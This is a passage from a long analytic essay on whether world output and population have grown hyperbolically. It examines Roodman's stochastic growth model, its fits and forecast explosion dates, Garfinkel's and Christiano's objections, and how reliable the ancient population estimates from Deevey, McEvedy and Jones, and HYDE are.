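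That is a good argument against treating constant growth as the natural default, but a weaker one for acceleration, because an unstable system can also stall or collapse. The United States also fits the argument poorly, since output per person there has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820.

### If ideas get harder to find, or people stop having more children

Roodman tested how steeply returns to research could fall before his result failed. In his example, growth is unstable as long as φ is above −9. His φ has nearly the same meaning as Kremer's, except that research uses output rather than people. He estimated φ at about −3 from data on American research between 1930 and 2015, assembled by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. That estimate implies that returns fall steeply, but it is well above −9.

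The margin between the estimate and the threshold depends on the share of output that goes to land and other fixed resources, which Roodman set at 0.1. At Kremer's one-third, the threshold rises from −9 to −2, so the estimate of −3 falls below the threshold for accelerating growth. Kremer's own formula is also sensitive to this share. When research input is measured in people instead of money, the American data give a φ of −2.1. If ψ is 1, B is then about 0.7 for a land share of 0.1 and just below zero for a share of one-third.

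This is probably what Garfinkel meant when he objected that newer data on a key parameter might remove the hyperbolic result, depending on the method of estimation. Kremer had estimated φ = 0.4 by a different method, but he assumed that B was 1 in the past, so his figure can't support B = 1. However, a number from twentieth-century American laboratories is weak evidence about ancient farmers. So the theory doesn't guarantee a positive B, but the objection doesn't establish that B was zero.

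Even where the instability remains, it may develop slowly. With a φ of −3 and a resource share of 0.1, Roodman's equations imply a B for output of only about 0.1. An economy growing at 3% a year would then be roughly three centuries from its singularity.

The loop also needs extra output to produce extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labour, capital and technology all increased with output over the last 10,000 years, and that the demographic transition helps explain why growth later became steady. Kremer's fuller model also includes this transition. Population can only grow so fast, so income starts to rise once technology improves faster than population can keep up. *Population, Technology, and Growth* has a similar middle phase, in which population growth absorbs much of the extra output but not all of it. Kremer assumes that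 people have fewer children once income passes some level. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology then tends towards ψ/(1−φ) times that of population, and if population stops growing, technology keeps improving, but at an ever lower percentage rate. Kremer notes in a footnote that without the demographic transition his equation would send population to infinity.

In Roodman's example, neither change alone necessarily prevents runaway growth. If population grows at a fixed rate but φ is −0.5, his illustrative value, his stability condition still implies runaway growth, because technology, capital and skills can keep adding to one another. If φ is instead −3, growth settles at about twice the growth rate of population. Much depends on whether skills can keep accumulating without more people to hold them. If they can't, growth settles even when φ is −0.5, though only just.

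### How much of early growth came from ideas?

Garfinkel also objects that Kremer overstates the role of innovation in preindustrial growth, a view he based on what he called some shallow reading on the history of agriculture. He later gave China as an example, relying on his memory of a book on its economic history. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 CE seems to have come from new crops, such as early-ripening rice from Champa and later crops from the Americas. Farmers also drained marshes and terraced hills, and larger markets led to better use of existing resources. Better tools and techniques seem to have mattered less.

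New crops fit the model easily. A new crop raises the output of the same land and workers, so it counts as technology in Kremer's sense. Garfinkel accepted that one could see the arrival of American crops as a result of earlier progress, since it took ships to fetch them. New farmland is harder to fit. If people clear land as fast as their numbers grow, output can keep pace with population without any new ideas. Growth from this source would be exponential, with no rise in the growth rate, and it has to end when the land runs out.

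Garfinkel also doubted that institutions, culture and sources of energy were minor enough to leave out. Roodman replied that economists' "technology" already includes them, because it covers everything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs. More people may also mean more societies trying different arrangements that others can copy. Garfinkel was not persuaded that institutions improve by accumulating ideas in this way, and thought deeper structural forces usually shaped them.

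The broad definition helps the model but makes it harder to justify the assumption that a larger population innovates faster. Twice as many people could plausibly think of twice as many improvements to a plough, but it is much less obvious that they would improve property law or the habits of merchants twice as fast. The main evidence that all of these improve faster as population grows is the correlation that the model was meant to explain. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, added in the same discussion that an invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that uses it. A brilliant advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming.

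In another test, which he admitted was unfair, Garfinkel imagined the world of 10,000 BCE enlarged until it held as many people as in 2020, but otherwise unchanged. If φ is even slightly below 1, then in the general model these billions of hunter-gatherers would soon improve their technology faster than people do today, because there are as many potential inventors and the easy discoveries remain. Few historians would expect that of a world without writing, cities or stored wealth, and Kremer's simple equation leaves out whatever makes them doubt it.

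## How does a model with random shocks fit the history of world output?

The growth equation produces only one history from a given starting size, so it leaves out chance events such as the Black Death or an unusually good century. Roodman built a version with random shocks at every moment, which yields a range of possible histories, each with a probability. His paper is dated June 2020, and the version he posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 still uses data ending in 2019. He wrote in a plain-language companion that he had hoped randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But in his preferred fit, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

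### Why shocks belong inside the equation

If growth depends on size, a plague that kills a third of the population slows later growth and shifts the whole later path. The simplest way to fit a hyperbola misses this effect because it fits the curve to calendar time and treats each point's distance from the curve as an error. These errors are usually assumed to be unrelated, so the plague makes no difference to the best guess for a century later.

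Kremer's regression handles this better, because it predicts growth in each period from population at the start of that period. But it treats each period as a single step with one random error added at the end. Roodman objects that such a rule can't hold for periods of different lengths. If it holds for five-year steps, it can't also hold for ten-year steps, because the shock in the first five years changes the growth rate in the next five.

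Suppose an economy of size 100 grows by 10% in a decade, and B = 1. Without shocks, it reaches 110 after the first decade, then grows by 11% to 122.1 in the second. If a good shock adds 10 percentage points to growth in the first decade, the economy reaches 120, then grows by 12% to 134.4. A bad shock of the same size leaves it at 100, and it then grows by 10% to 110. The good outcome is 12.3 above the path without shocks, and the bad one is 12.1 below it. This asymmetry hardly matters over two decades, but over thousands of years it produces a long upper tail of histories in which output took off early, which a regression with ordinary symmetric errors misses.

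The uneven gaps in the data make the problem worse. The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, while the last two are only nine years apart. He makes the model's time steps infinitely short, so that the same rule produces growth over a decade or a millennium. This requires stochastic calculus, which Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century and which financial economists use to price options.

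### Growth, depreciation and shocks

Roodman's equation for GWP, Y, is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the earlier growth equation. The second adds or removes a constant percentage each year, and a negative δ represents depreciation. In the third term, σ sets the size of the shocks, and dW is a tiny step of a continuous random walk (a Wiener process) whose variance after t years is t.

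Dividing by Y gives an average growth rate of s·Y^B + δ, with shocks whose standard deviation over a year is about σ·Y^(B/2). So growth becomes more volatile as the economy gets larger. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable, but he warned that because it is inflexible, the fit might give a wrong estimate of how random history has been.

The model clearly overstates how much growth has varied in recent decades. At the 2019 level of gross world product (GWP), the preferred estimates imply that yearly growth has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. In the accompanying data, yearly growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019.

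Depreciation also creates a threshold at Y = (−δ/s)^(1/B). Without shocks, GWP would stay constant if it started at the threshold, shrink if it started below it, and grow towards a singularity if it started above it. With shocks, either outcome is possible from any starting point, though decline is very unlikely from far above the threshold.

### Turning infinity into zero

The substitution that solved the smooth equation, X = Y^(−B), also works here, and X still reaches zero when GWP is infinite. The equation becomes

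dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

with

a = σ²B²/2  
b = −B·δ  
c = −B·s + σ²B(B+1)/2

The first part of c is the s·B that X lost every year in the smooth model without depreciation. The second part comes from Itô's rules. X is a curved function of Y, so equal upward and downward shocks to Y raise X slightly on average.

The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951. The economists John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross later used a version of it that is now a standard model of interest rates. Unlike most stochastic equations, it has an exact solution, which gives the probability distribution of X at any later time from its value today. Converting X back into Y gives the distribution for GWP.

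With GWP in billions of dollars, X was about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE and 0.00207 in 2019 under the preferred estimates. The constant c is −0.0000723 a year and depreciation barely matters at the present size, so X reaches zero a little under 29 years after 2019, in 2047.

### What happens at the boundary

Shocks can make X reach zero early or late, and the equation needs a rule for what happens next. With a reflecting boundary, X immediately rises again, so GWP returns from infinity at once, whereas with an absorbing boundary X stays at zero and GWP stays infinite.

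Roodman fitted both versions and kept the one that made the data more probable, which was the absorbing one every time. At X = 0 the other terms vanish and only c can move the path, so the path can bounce back only if c is positive. Every fitted c was negative, which largely ruled out the other version.

An absorbing boundary at infinity isn't a claim that an economy could get there and stay. It makes it possible to count the share of paths that have exploded by a given date. After t years that share is

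1 − F(λ), where λ = b·X₀/(a·(1 − e^(−bt)))

Here X₀ is the starting value of X, and F is the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution with shape parameter 1 − c/a. The median explosion date is when half the paths have exploded. Average GWP is not useful for such forecasts because it is infinite once any share of the paths, however small, has exploded.

If b is zero, meaning there is no depreciation, λ shrinks towards zero over time and every path eventually explodes. If b is positive, λ levels off at b·X₀/a, and some paths never explode.

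### Fitting the model, and a test on artificial histories

Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the observed history most probable. For any set of values, the formula gives the probability density of each observation given the previous one, such as $741 billion in 1820 given $397 billion in 1700. Multiplying these densities gives the likelihood of the whole series. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are less certain.

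To compare this with Kremer's method, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from his preferred fit, in steps of a tenth of a year. Each started at the GWP of 10,000 BCE and ran until it reached $100 trillion or lasted 25,000 years. He discarded histories that ended lower than they began and took 36 observations from each of the others, spaced in the same proportions as the real ones. He then used both methods to estimate B, whose true value in the simulations was 0.552.

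Maximum likelihood gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Kremer's regression gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.136 that were too high by 0.019 on average. As a rule of thumb, the regression would need about seven times as much data to be equally precise. Maximum likelihood failed to converge in 2.9% of cases, and the regression in 1.2%.

Roodman acknowledged that theory guaranteed such a result, since the artificial histories came from the model that maximum likelihood assumes. So the test measures how much precision Kremer's method loses if that model is true. It can't show that real history followed the model, and the standard error of 0.05 on the real estimate also depends on the model being true.

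### Four versions of world output

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two start in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, after 1950, one version has a figure for every year and the other has one per decade, plus 2019. The table gives standard errors in brackets. The growth rates in the fourth column follow from his estimates and can be compared with actual growth of 2.9% in 2019.

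| Start and data after 1950 | B | Median explosion date, from 2019 | Model's average growth at 2019 GWP | Chance of never exploding, from the first observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE, annual | 0.518 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) | 5.0% | 98% |
| 1 million BCE, decennial | 0.629 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) | 8.5% | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE, annual | 0.429 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) | 4.4% | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE, decennial (preferred) | 0.552 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | 7.1% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

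In all four, B is many standard errors above zero. Roodman also compared each fit with a version that sets s to zero, which leaves exponential growth with shocks, and rejected that version every time (p < 0.001). This is strong evidence against one constant growth rate for all of history but, as with Kremer's regression, it doesn't rule out one or two sudden jumps.

The choice between annual and decennial data moves the median date by 19 years in the longer series and 26 in the shorter. The model allows for uneven spacing, so if it were right, Roodman could have used every annual figure and the extra observations would only have added information. But he suspected that annual output tends to return to a trend, so that a boom year is often followed by slower growth. The model takes account only of the current level of GWP, not of how fast it has just grown. In a fit to annual data, the slowdown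 after a boom may therefore look like an effect of high GWP. All the annual figures come from the top of the GWP range, so this error would lower B.

That argument is reasonable, but the annual figures may also be a warning. They vary little from one year to the next, so slow growth is harder to explain as bad luck. When the model is fitted to them, its shocks to yearly growth at the 2019 level of output have a standard deviation of under 5 percentage points instead of about 10, and its average growth rate is much closer to the actual one. Roodman only "mildly" preferred the decennial version. The two dates are 26 years apart, more than three times the 8-year standard error for 2047, which doesn't include uncertainty about which data to use.

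The growth column shows another weakness of the forecasts. Because growth in the model depends only on the current level of GWP, decades of slow growth have no direct effect on the next year. They affect the forecast only through the parameter estimates, which also draw on all the earlier data back to 10,000 BCE. In the preferred forecast, average growth therefore jumps immediately from 2.9% to 7.1%. Davidson compared long-run fits like this one with the steady growth of income in the richest countries, and put more weight on the recent record for near-term predictions because its data are newer and better.

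Roodman started in 10,000 BCE so that the whole period would fall after the origin of language, which the dating he followed puts at 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He argued that ideas could spread much faster once people had language, so a single set of parameters for the periods before and after is hard to defend. The later start also removes the three most conjectural observations in the series.

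Removing them hardly changes the broad forecast from 2019, but it greatly changes the model's account of the past. In the full annual sample, the threshold for growth is $77 million and GWP in 1 million BCE is only $50 million, so humanity starts below the threshold. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that point. One exploded within 250,000 years, and all the others declined. He offered two explanations. Humanity may have been extremely lucky, and only in a lucky world would anyone exist to fit models to GWP. Or the model may be badly incomplete, which he thought it surely was. In particular, it has nothing like the Malthusian balance between income and population, which could hold a small population steady for a very long time.

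Roodman also converted the preferred estimate of B into φ, which measures whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder, and got 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. He had got about −3 from American data since 1930. The long series therefore shows no clear tendency for ideas to become harder to find, even if they have in the last century. The conversion assumes that output is proportional to the inputs other than technology, with no fixed supply of land limiting it.

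### Alternative histories

In Roodman's companion, a graph of twenty simulations of the preferred model shows how much chance matters. All start with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, but one explodes by 3000 BCE and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman imagined that in the early one somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed. The median explosion date from that starting point is 1527, so the real world is a little late by the model's standards, although the standard error on that date is more than 3,000 years.

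Roodman then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing slightly different parameters for each to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Actual GWP mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. He called this the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen.

The fit is good, but the test is not demanding. The parameters came from the same series, and the simulated paths spread so widely that a history could stray far from the trend and still be near the middle of them. His formal tests predict each observation from the one before, which leaves much less room for error.

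### Population, income per person and France

Roodman also fitted the model to three other series, all starting in 10,000 BCE with decennial data after 1950.

| Series | B | Median explosion date, from 2019 | Median explosion date, from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.558 (0.07) | 2175 (48 years) | 1831 |
| GWP per person | 1.699 (0.34) | 2028 (5 years) | 6822 BCE |
| Income per person in France | 0.945 (0.26) | 2065 (43 years) | 6674 BCE |

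The population fit resembles the one for GWP, and its B is about half Kremer's 1.03. The median date is much later than for GWP, probably because of the unexpected worldwide fall in birth rates, Roodman thought. At the 2019 population, the fitted equation gives growth of 1.2% a year, close to the actual 1.1%, so the population forecast doesn't begin with a large jump. However, it still assumes that growth will speed up again.

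The fits to income per person fail. Starting from income in 10,000 BCE, the median path becomes infinite in about 3,000 years, long before the invention of writing. The model can match the steep rise in income of the last few centuries only with a high B, which makes it hard to keep income flat before then. At an income of $400 a year, the estimates imply average growth of about 0.017% a year, which is eleven times the growth in Roodman's series between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and this growth speeds up as income rises.

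An equation with only one variable can't include the Malthusian pull of income per person back towards subsistence, because income per person depends on both output and population. A richer society can invest its output in more people, machines or research, and how income per person changes depends on the balance between them.

Roodman used France to represent the world's richest economies because it was close to the richest in both Roman and modern times and has good records from the late thirteenth century on. But the series has only 21 observations, and for 10,000 and 5000 BCE he had to use his figures for the world. The evidence against plain exponential growth is also weaker for France than for the other series (p = 0.016).

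The forecasts also contradict one another. GWP is population multiplied by GWP per person, so if GWP per person became infinite in 2028, GWP would too, rather than in 2047. Roodman thought the model suited GWP best, since it makes sense to say that a society invests part of its GWP in producing more.

### Where the predictions go wrong

To test the fit, Roodman used the model to predict each GWP figure from the one before, then recorded the actual figure's percentile in the predicted distribution. A figure at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of the predicted outcomes. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and knowing one should not help predict the next.

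Roodman tested whether the percentiles were evenly spread with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their distribution and an even one. Both samples with annual data failed. Both with decennial data passed, though Roodman allowed that this might be only because they are smaller, which makes unevenness harder to detect. All four samples failed the test for independence, with p = 0.007 for the preferred sample. Neighboring percentiles tend to be both high or both low, just as Kremer's errors came in runs.

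Applying the preferred estimates to Roodman's data shows where the runs are. The predictions and percentiles in the table are approximate.

| Year | Predicted from | Median prediction | Actual GWP | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1700 | $0.65 trillion | $0.74 trillion | 65th |
| 1870 | 1820 | $0.98 trillion | $1.13 trillion | 74th |
| 1913 | 1870 | $1.5 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 99th |
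| 1960 | 1950 | $6.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion | 96th |
| 1970 | 1960 | $10 trillion | $14 trillion | 92nd |
| 1980 | 1970 | $18 trillion | $20 trillion | 67th |
| 1990 | 1980 | $28 trillion | $27 trillion | 43rd |
| 2000 | 1990 | $41 trillion | $37 trillion | 34th |
| 2010 | 2000 | $61 trillion | $54 trillion | 34th |
| 2019 | 2010 | $95 trillion | $74 trillion | 22nd |

The percentiles rise through the Industrial Revolution and drift down after 1960. No single figure since then is very improbable, partly because the model allows for such large shocks, but the steady decline is harder to attribute to chance.

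These predictions use parameters fitted to the whole series, so the estimates used to predict the Industrial Revolution already reflect it. Roodman therefore repeated the exercise, basing each prediction only on earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, compared with about the 65th when the fit includes later data. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had been fitted to the growth that preceded them.

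If the percentiles were independent, the chance of three in a row above the 90th among the fourteen Roodman tested would be only about 1%. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century had probably broken with the past. The same exercise gave low percentiles for recent decades. In the paper he described the observations since 1960 as low, while in the companion piece he singled out the four from 1990 onwards.

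He had originally asked whether the Industrial Revolution was just noise around a steadily accelerating trend. The answer was no, at least for noise of the kind in his model. The later failure matters more for the forecast, because by 2019 the model had been predicting too much growth for about three decades, and the date of 2047 requires this overprediction to stop immediately.

### A chance of 1 in 10⁶⁹

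The probability of never exploding, 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰, comes from the formula for the share of exploded paths. As time goes on, λ falls to b·X₀/a, which is about 0.012 when the forecast starts in 2019. The probability is then roughly 0.012 raised to the power 23.8, divided by a 24-digit number.

Even within the model, that probability is extremely imprecise. It depends on b, the depreciation parameter, whose standard error is nearly four times the estimate. Raising b by one standard error, with everything else fixed, increases the probability to about 10⁻⁵³. If b is zero, the probability is exactly zero.

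For a start in 10,000 BCE, the paper gives a corresponding figure of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 6 billion. The companion gives 1 in 100 million, which matches the standard error in the paper's table, not the estimate.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that the equation will hold forever. In the equation, GWP can avoid infinity only if a run of ordinary bad shocks lasts long enough to bring the economy down near its threshold, which is $69 million a year in the preferred fit, or about a millionth of current world output. The equation leaves out any limit on resources and any lasting change in how growth responds to size. It also leaves out sudden catastrophes, because its shocks arrive as a continuous random walk.

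Roodman's simulations allow for error in the model's parameters but, as he noted, not in its form. Any realistic estimate of the chance of no explosion depends mostly on the second kind of error. Someone who was 99% sure that the equation would keep holding, and who thought output would stay finite if it didn't, would put that chance at 1%, about 10⁶⁷ times the model's figure.

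## Where do the ancient population figures come from, and how wrong could they be?

No country held a modern census before the late eighteenth century, and most countries began in the nineteenth, so every earlier world total is an estimate. The estimates behind the hyperbolic fits come mostly from two works, a magazine article of 1960 and an atlas of 1978. Later compilers have reused them so often that they now look like a consensus. Errors in the population estimates carry over to ancient output, because compilers mostly calculate early GWP by multiplying population by an assumed income per person.

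### Two works behind many series

In the autumn of 1960, around the time of the doomsday paper, the ecologist Edward Deevey published a rough population series in *Scientific American* going back to 1 million BCE. He later called his treatment "not very professional". For the period before farming, he used the usual method of multiplying the area of the regions people had reached by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Estimates made this way rise slowly as people spread to new continents, regardless of how population changed in the places where they already lived.

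The second work is the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and Richard Jones. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces which sources later researchers used. Kremer took several figures for dates before 10,000 BCE from Deevey, most later ones from the atlas, and those from 1920 onwards from the United Nations. Maddison relied heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500.

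Many recent papers use HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which its Dutch compilers built to study past land use. HYDE is not an independent source, because its figures before 1950 come largely from the atlas, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, according to *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017). Livi-Bacci took his early figures from another demographer, Jean-Noël Biraben. Our World in Data's *Population* (2026) uses HYDE up to 1799 and the Gapminder foundation's series from 1800 to 1949, which Our World in Data traces mainly to Maddison. Yakovenko fitted his curves to this combined series, so much of his ancient data comes from the same atlas that Kremer used 32 years earlier.

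DeLong (1998) plotted eight population series on one graph and warned that their agreement does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". Agreement between estimates is good evidence if they were made separately, but an estimate copied from another adds no evidence.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The figures are as regular as that origin would suggest. The copy of Kremer's series that Jones (1999) used for his own model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* has 7 million people in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. Population roughly doubles every thousand years, with no visible effect from famine, drought or epidemics. A regression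 treats these figures as separate observations, but they may amount to one guess about the growth rate.

### Filling in countries without data

*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) calls the atlas's figures before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had almost no data on Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they still gave figures for those periods. For Burma, they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their series starts in 400 BCE.

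McEvedy and Jones often seem to have chosen a growth rate first and calculated the population from it. Guinnane found that population exactly doubles between 1 and 1000 CE in 35% of the countries with figures for both dates. McEvedy and Jones also borrowed figures from neighbouring countries. They give Afghanistan half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900, and they give Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800.

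Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who compare countries, but the borrowed growth rates also affect world totals. Errors in eighty independent estimates would partly cancel in the sum, but an error in a growth rate that McEvedy and Jones applied to dozens of countries pushes all of those estimates in the same direction, so summing them does little to reduce it.

The compilers also estimated populations by asking how many people a given kind of farming could support. This is awkward for Kremer's model, in which technology determines population, because some of the figures used to test it rest on a similar assumption.

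England and Wales provide a rare check on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the census of 1841 and worked back to 1541 using estimates of births, deaths and migration. They found growth of 0.5% a year from 1600 to 1650, a slight decline over the next fifty years, and growth of 0.26% a year from 1700 to 1750. The atlas implies 0.32%, 0.26% and 0.10% for the same periods. McEvedy and Jones therefore missed half a century of stagnation in one of the best-documented places in the world, and their growth rates for places without parish registers are presumably less accurate.

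Their world total for 1 CE is more troubling for anyone studying acceleration. It was about 100 million below the accepted total for 1000, and they defended it partly on the grounds that it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". The demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr called this "a dangerous circularity". Biraben dismissed the atlas's data for the same reason, and complained that most authors avoid the difficulties of estimating ancient population by assuming more or less regular exponential growth. Yakovenko found that population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, but this pattern may be a result of how compilers fill gaps in the data rather than how population actually grew.

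### HYDE's error ranges

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues estimate the error in their world population totals at 95% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in 1 CE, 50% in 850, 25% in 1700 and 5% in 1900. The bounds they give for 10,000 BCE are slightly wider than 95% implies.

| Date | HYDE's estimate (millions) | HYDE's range (millions) | Other published estimates (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 | 1 to 20 |
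| 5000 BCE | 19 | 2 to 36 | 5 to 20 |
| 1 CE | 232 | 58 to 406 | 170 to 330 |
| 1700 | 592 | 444 to 740 | 410 to 680 |
| 1900 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 | 1,571 to 1,710 |

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues based these uncertainty ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgment, so they are not standard errors. For early dates they deliberately went outside the published range. That was sensible, because estimates that share a source will be closer together than their real uncertainty warrants. They also defended the underlying data on the grounds that the resulting growth rates seem plausible. That may be good enough for mapping ancient fields, but it is little help in finding out what the growth rates were.

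The problem remains in newer versions of HYDE. Klein Goldewijk (2025), in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, lists radiocarbon evidence on when and where farming began in Eurasia among the main updates, but no new evidence on how many people there were.

Estimates of B can depend heavily on which population figure a compiler chooses for 5000 BCE. Kremer's series has 5 million people at that date, the bottom of the published range, while HYDE has 19 million, near the top. In Kremer's series, population grows about 0.0045% a year over the preceding 5,000 years and 0.071% over the following 5,000, nearly sixteen times as fast. In HYDE, the rates are 0.029% and 0.050%. Comparing the increase in growth rate with the increase in average population gives a rough B of 1.5 for Kremer's figures and 0.3 for HYDE's.

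That date also affects Garfinkel's regressions. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period before 1750, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Population growth over that interval is more than six times as fast in HYDE as in Kremer's series.

### How one number can remove the acceleration

The figure for 1 CE matters even more. In Kremer's series, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. It doubled every 1,850 years on average in the first period (5.41 doublings in 10,000 years) and every 1,135 years in the second (1.32 doublings in 1,500 years), so growth sped up.

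If the population in 1 CE was instead 50% higher, at 255 million, the first period has 5.99 doublings, one every 1,670 years. The second has only 0.74, a rate of one every 2,035 years, so growth slows between the two periods. The higher figure is well inside the published range. The next table shows the results for several other figures, keeping 4 million and 425 million at the two ends.

| People in 1 CE (millions) | Source of the figure | Doubling time before 1 CE (years) | Doubling time from 1 CE to 1500 (years) |
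|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | HYDE's lower bound | 2,590 | 520 |
| 170 | Kremer | 1,850 | 1,135 |
| 232 | HYDE's estimate | 1,710 | 1,720 |
| 255 | Kremer's figure plus half | 1,670 | 2,035 |
| 330 | highest published estimate | 1,570 | 4,110 |
| 406 | HYDE's upper bound | 1,500 | 22,700 |

With HYDE's central estimate, growth is almost exactly constant for 11,500 years. The acceleration in Kremer's figures depends on a population total for 1 CE at the bottom of the published range. McEvedy and Jones chose that total partly for the shape of the curve it produced.

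An error in a middle figure matters so much because it changes the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions. If the figure is too low, growth looks too slow before it and too fast after it. The second effect is larger because the second period contains so few doublings. The estimate for 10,000 BCE matters much less. Doubling it would slow growth in the first period to one doubling every 2,270 years. Removing the acceleration would require lowering it to about 380,000 people, less than a tenth of Kremer's figure.

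Purely random errors in the population estimates would tend to hide acceleration, so bad data do not always favour the hyperbola. If an estimate is too high, measured growth after it is too low, so populations that look large will seem to grow slowly, and B comes out too small. Guinnane points out that random error in an explanatory variable shrinks its estimated effect. This reasoning assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values, but McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones. More seriously, a compiler who adjusts totals to fit an expected curve can bias B in either direction.

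### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate ancient growth without relying on these compilers. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date charcoal, bone or seeds from an old settlement. If people always leave about the same amount of datable material per head, a century with twice as many people should yield twice as many finds. Researchers gather the dates from a region, convert each into a spread of likely calendar years and add up the spreads. The slope of the resulting curve gives an estimate of the population's growth rate, but the curve doesn't show how many people there were.

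Garfinkel looked at several regional studies of this kind, which often show isolated bursts of growth at different times in different places between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The studies usually attribute a burst to the start of intensive farming in the region, which would mean that farmers multiplied faster than the people who lived there before. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel's essay, thought the data might imply an average doubling time of about 2,000 years over the whole period, or growth of 0.035% a year. That is close to the doubling time of 1,850 years in Kremer's figures. Christiano took the doubling time from 1 CE to 1500 to be somewhere between 500 and 2,000 years, so growth may not have been any faster after 1 CE.

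Old material decays, erodes and gets buried, so recent centuries are overrepresented. At a hypothetical loss rate of 0.02% a year, a constant population would appear to grow by 0.02% a year, more than half the average growth rate that Christiano mentions. A constant loss rate would raise every estimated growth rate by the same amount, so it couldn't create apparent acceleration, but real losses vary with soil, climate and the kind of site.

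Sampling also distorts the counts, because archaeologists date what interests them and regions with well-funded universities or many building projects produce more dates. Archaeologists also have less need for radiocarbon once coins and written records can date a site, so the number of dates can fall while population rises. The method is therefore weakest for the period after 1 CE, which is half of the comparison.

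Christiano worried that a switch to farming could look like a surge in population even if numbers hardly changed. Farmers stay in one place, build houses and store grain, so they may leave far more datable rubbish per person than nomads do. He wanted to hear from someone who knew the techniques, but did not expect to find them reliable for this purpose. He also suspected that some researchers had identified the start of "intensive" farming from the rise in the curve, in which case intensive farming can't explain the rise. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for judging whether growth was hyperbolic.

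### Before farming and after 1500

Christiano accepted the main criticism of the ancient figures. He thought the population estimate for 1 CE could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would rule out any inference about whether growth sped up around then. But he saw 10,000 BCE to 1500 as only one of three roughly equally important periods, along with everything before 10,000 BCE and the five centuries after 1500, and growth still differs greatly between the three.

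Even if the ancient figures are very wrong, population grew much faster after 1500 than before. On Kremer's figures, it grew by an average of 0.041% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1500, then by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1950, when it reached 2.5 billion. Assumptions chosen to narrow this gap as far as possible might put the population in 10,000 BCE at only 220,000, 95% below HYDE's estimate, and raise Kremer's figure for 1500 by 31%, roughly HYDE's margin of error for that date. Growth is then 0.07% a year in the first period and 0.33% in the second, still nearly five times as fast. Estimates for the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries are also poor, so the exact path of the increase in growth is uncertain, but a large increase is not in serious doubt.

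Average population growth before 10,000 BCE must have been much slower than in the farming era, however badly Deevey estimated the numbers. If the population had always grown at the farming-era rate of 0.041% a year, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE would have descended from a single couple in about 46,000 BCE, but our species is around 300,000 years old.

A very low average growth rate could mean that population grew slowly throughout, as a hyperbola requires, or that it rose and fell around a fixed level until farming began. Christiano agreed that growth of exactly zero before farming would undermine the case for continuous acceleration, but said he thought it was slow and positive. Deevey's series can't show which happened, because his method produces growth whenever people move into new land.

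## Where do the ancient output figures come from, and do their errors matter?

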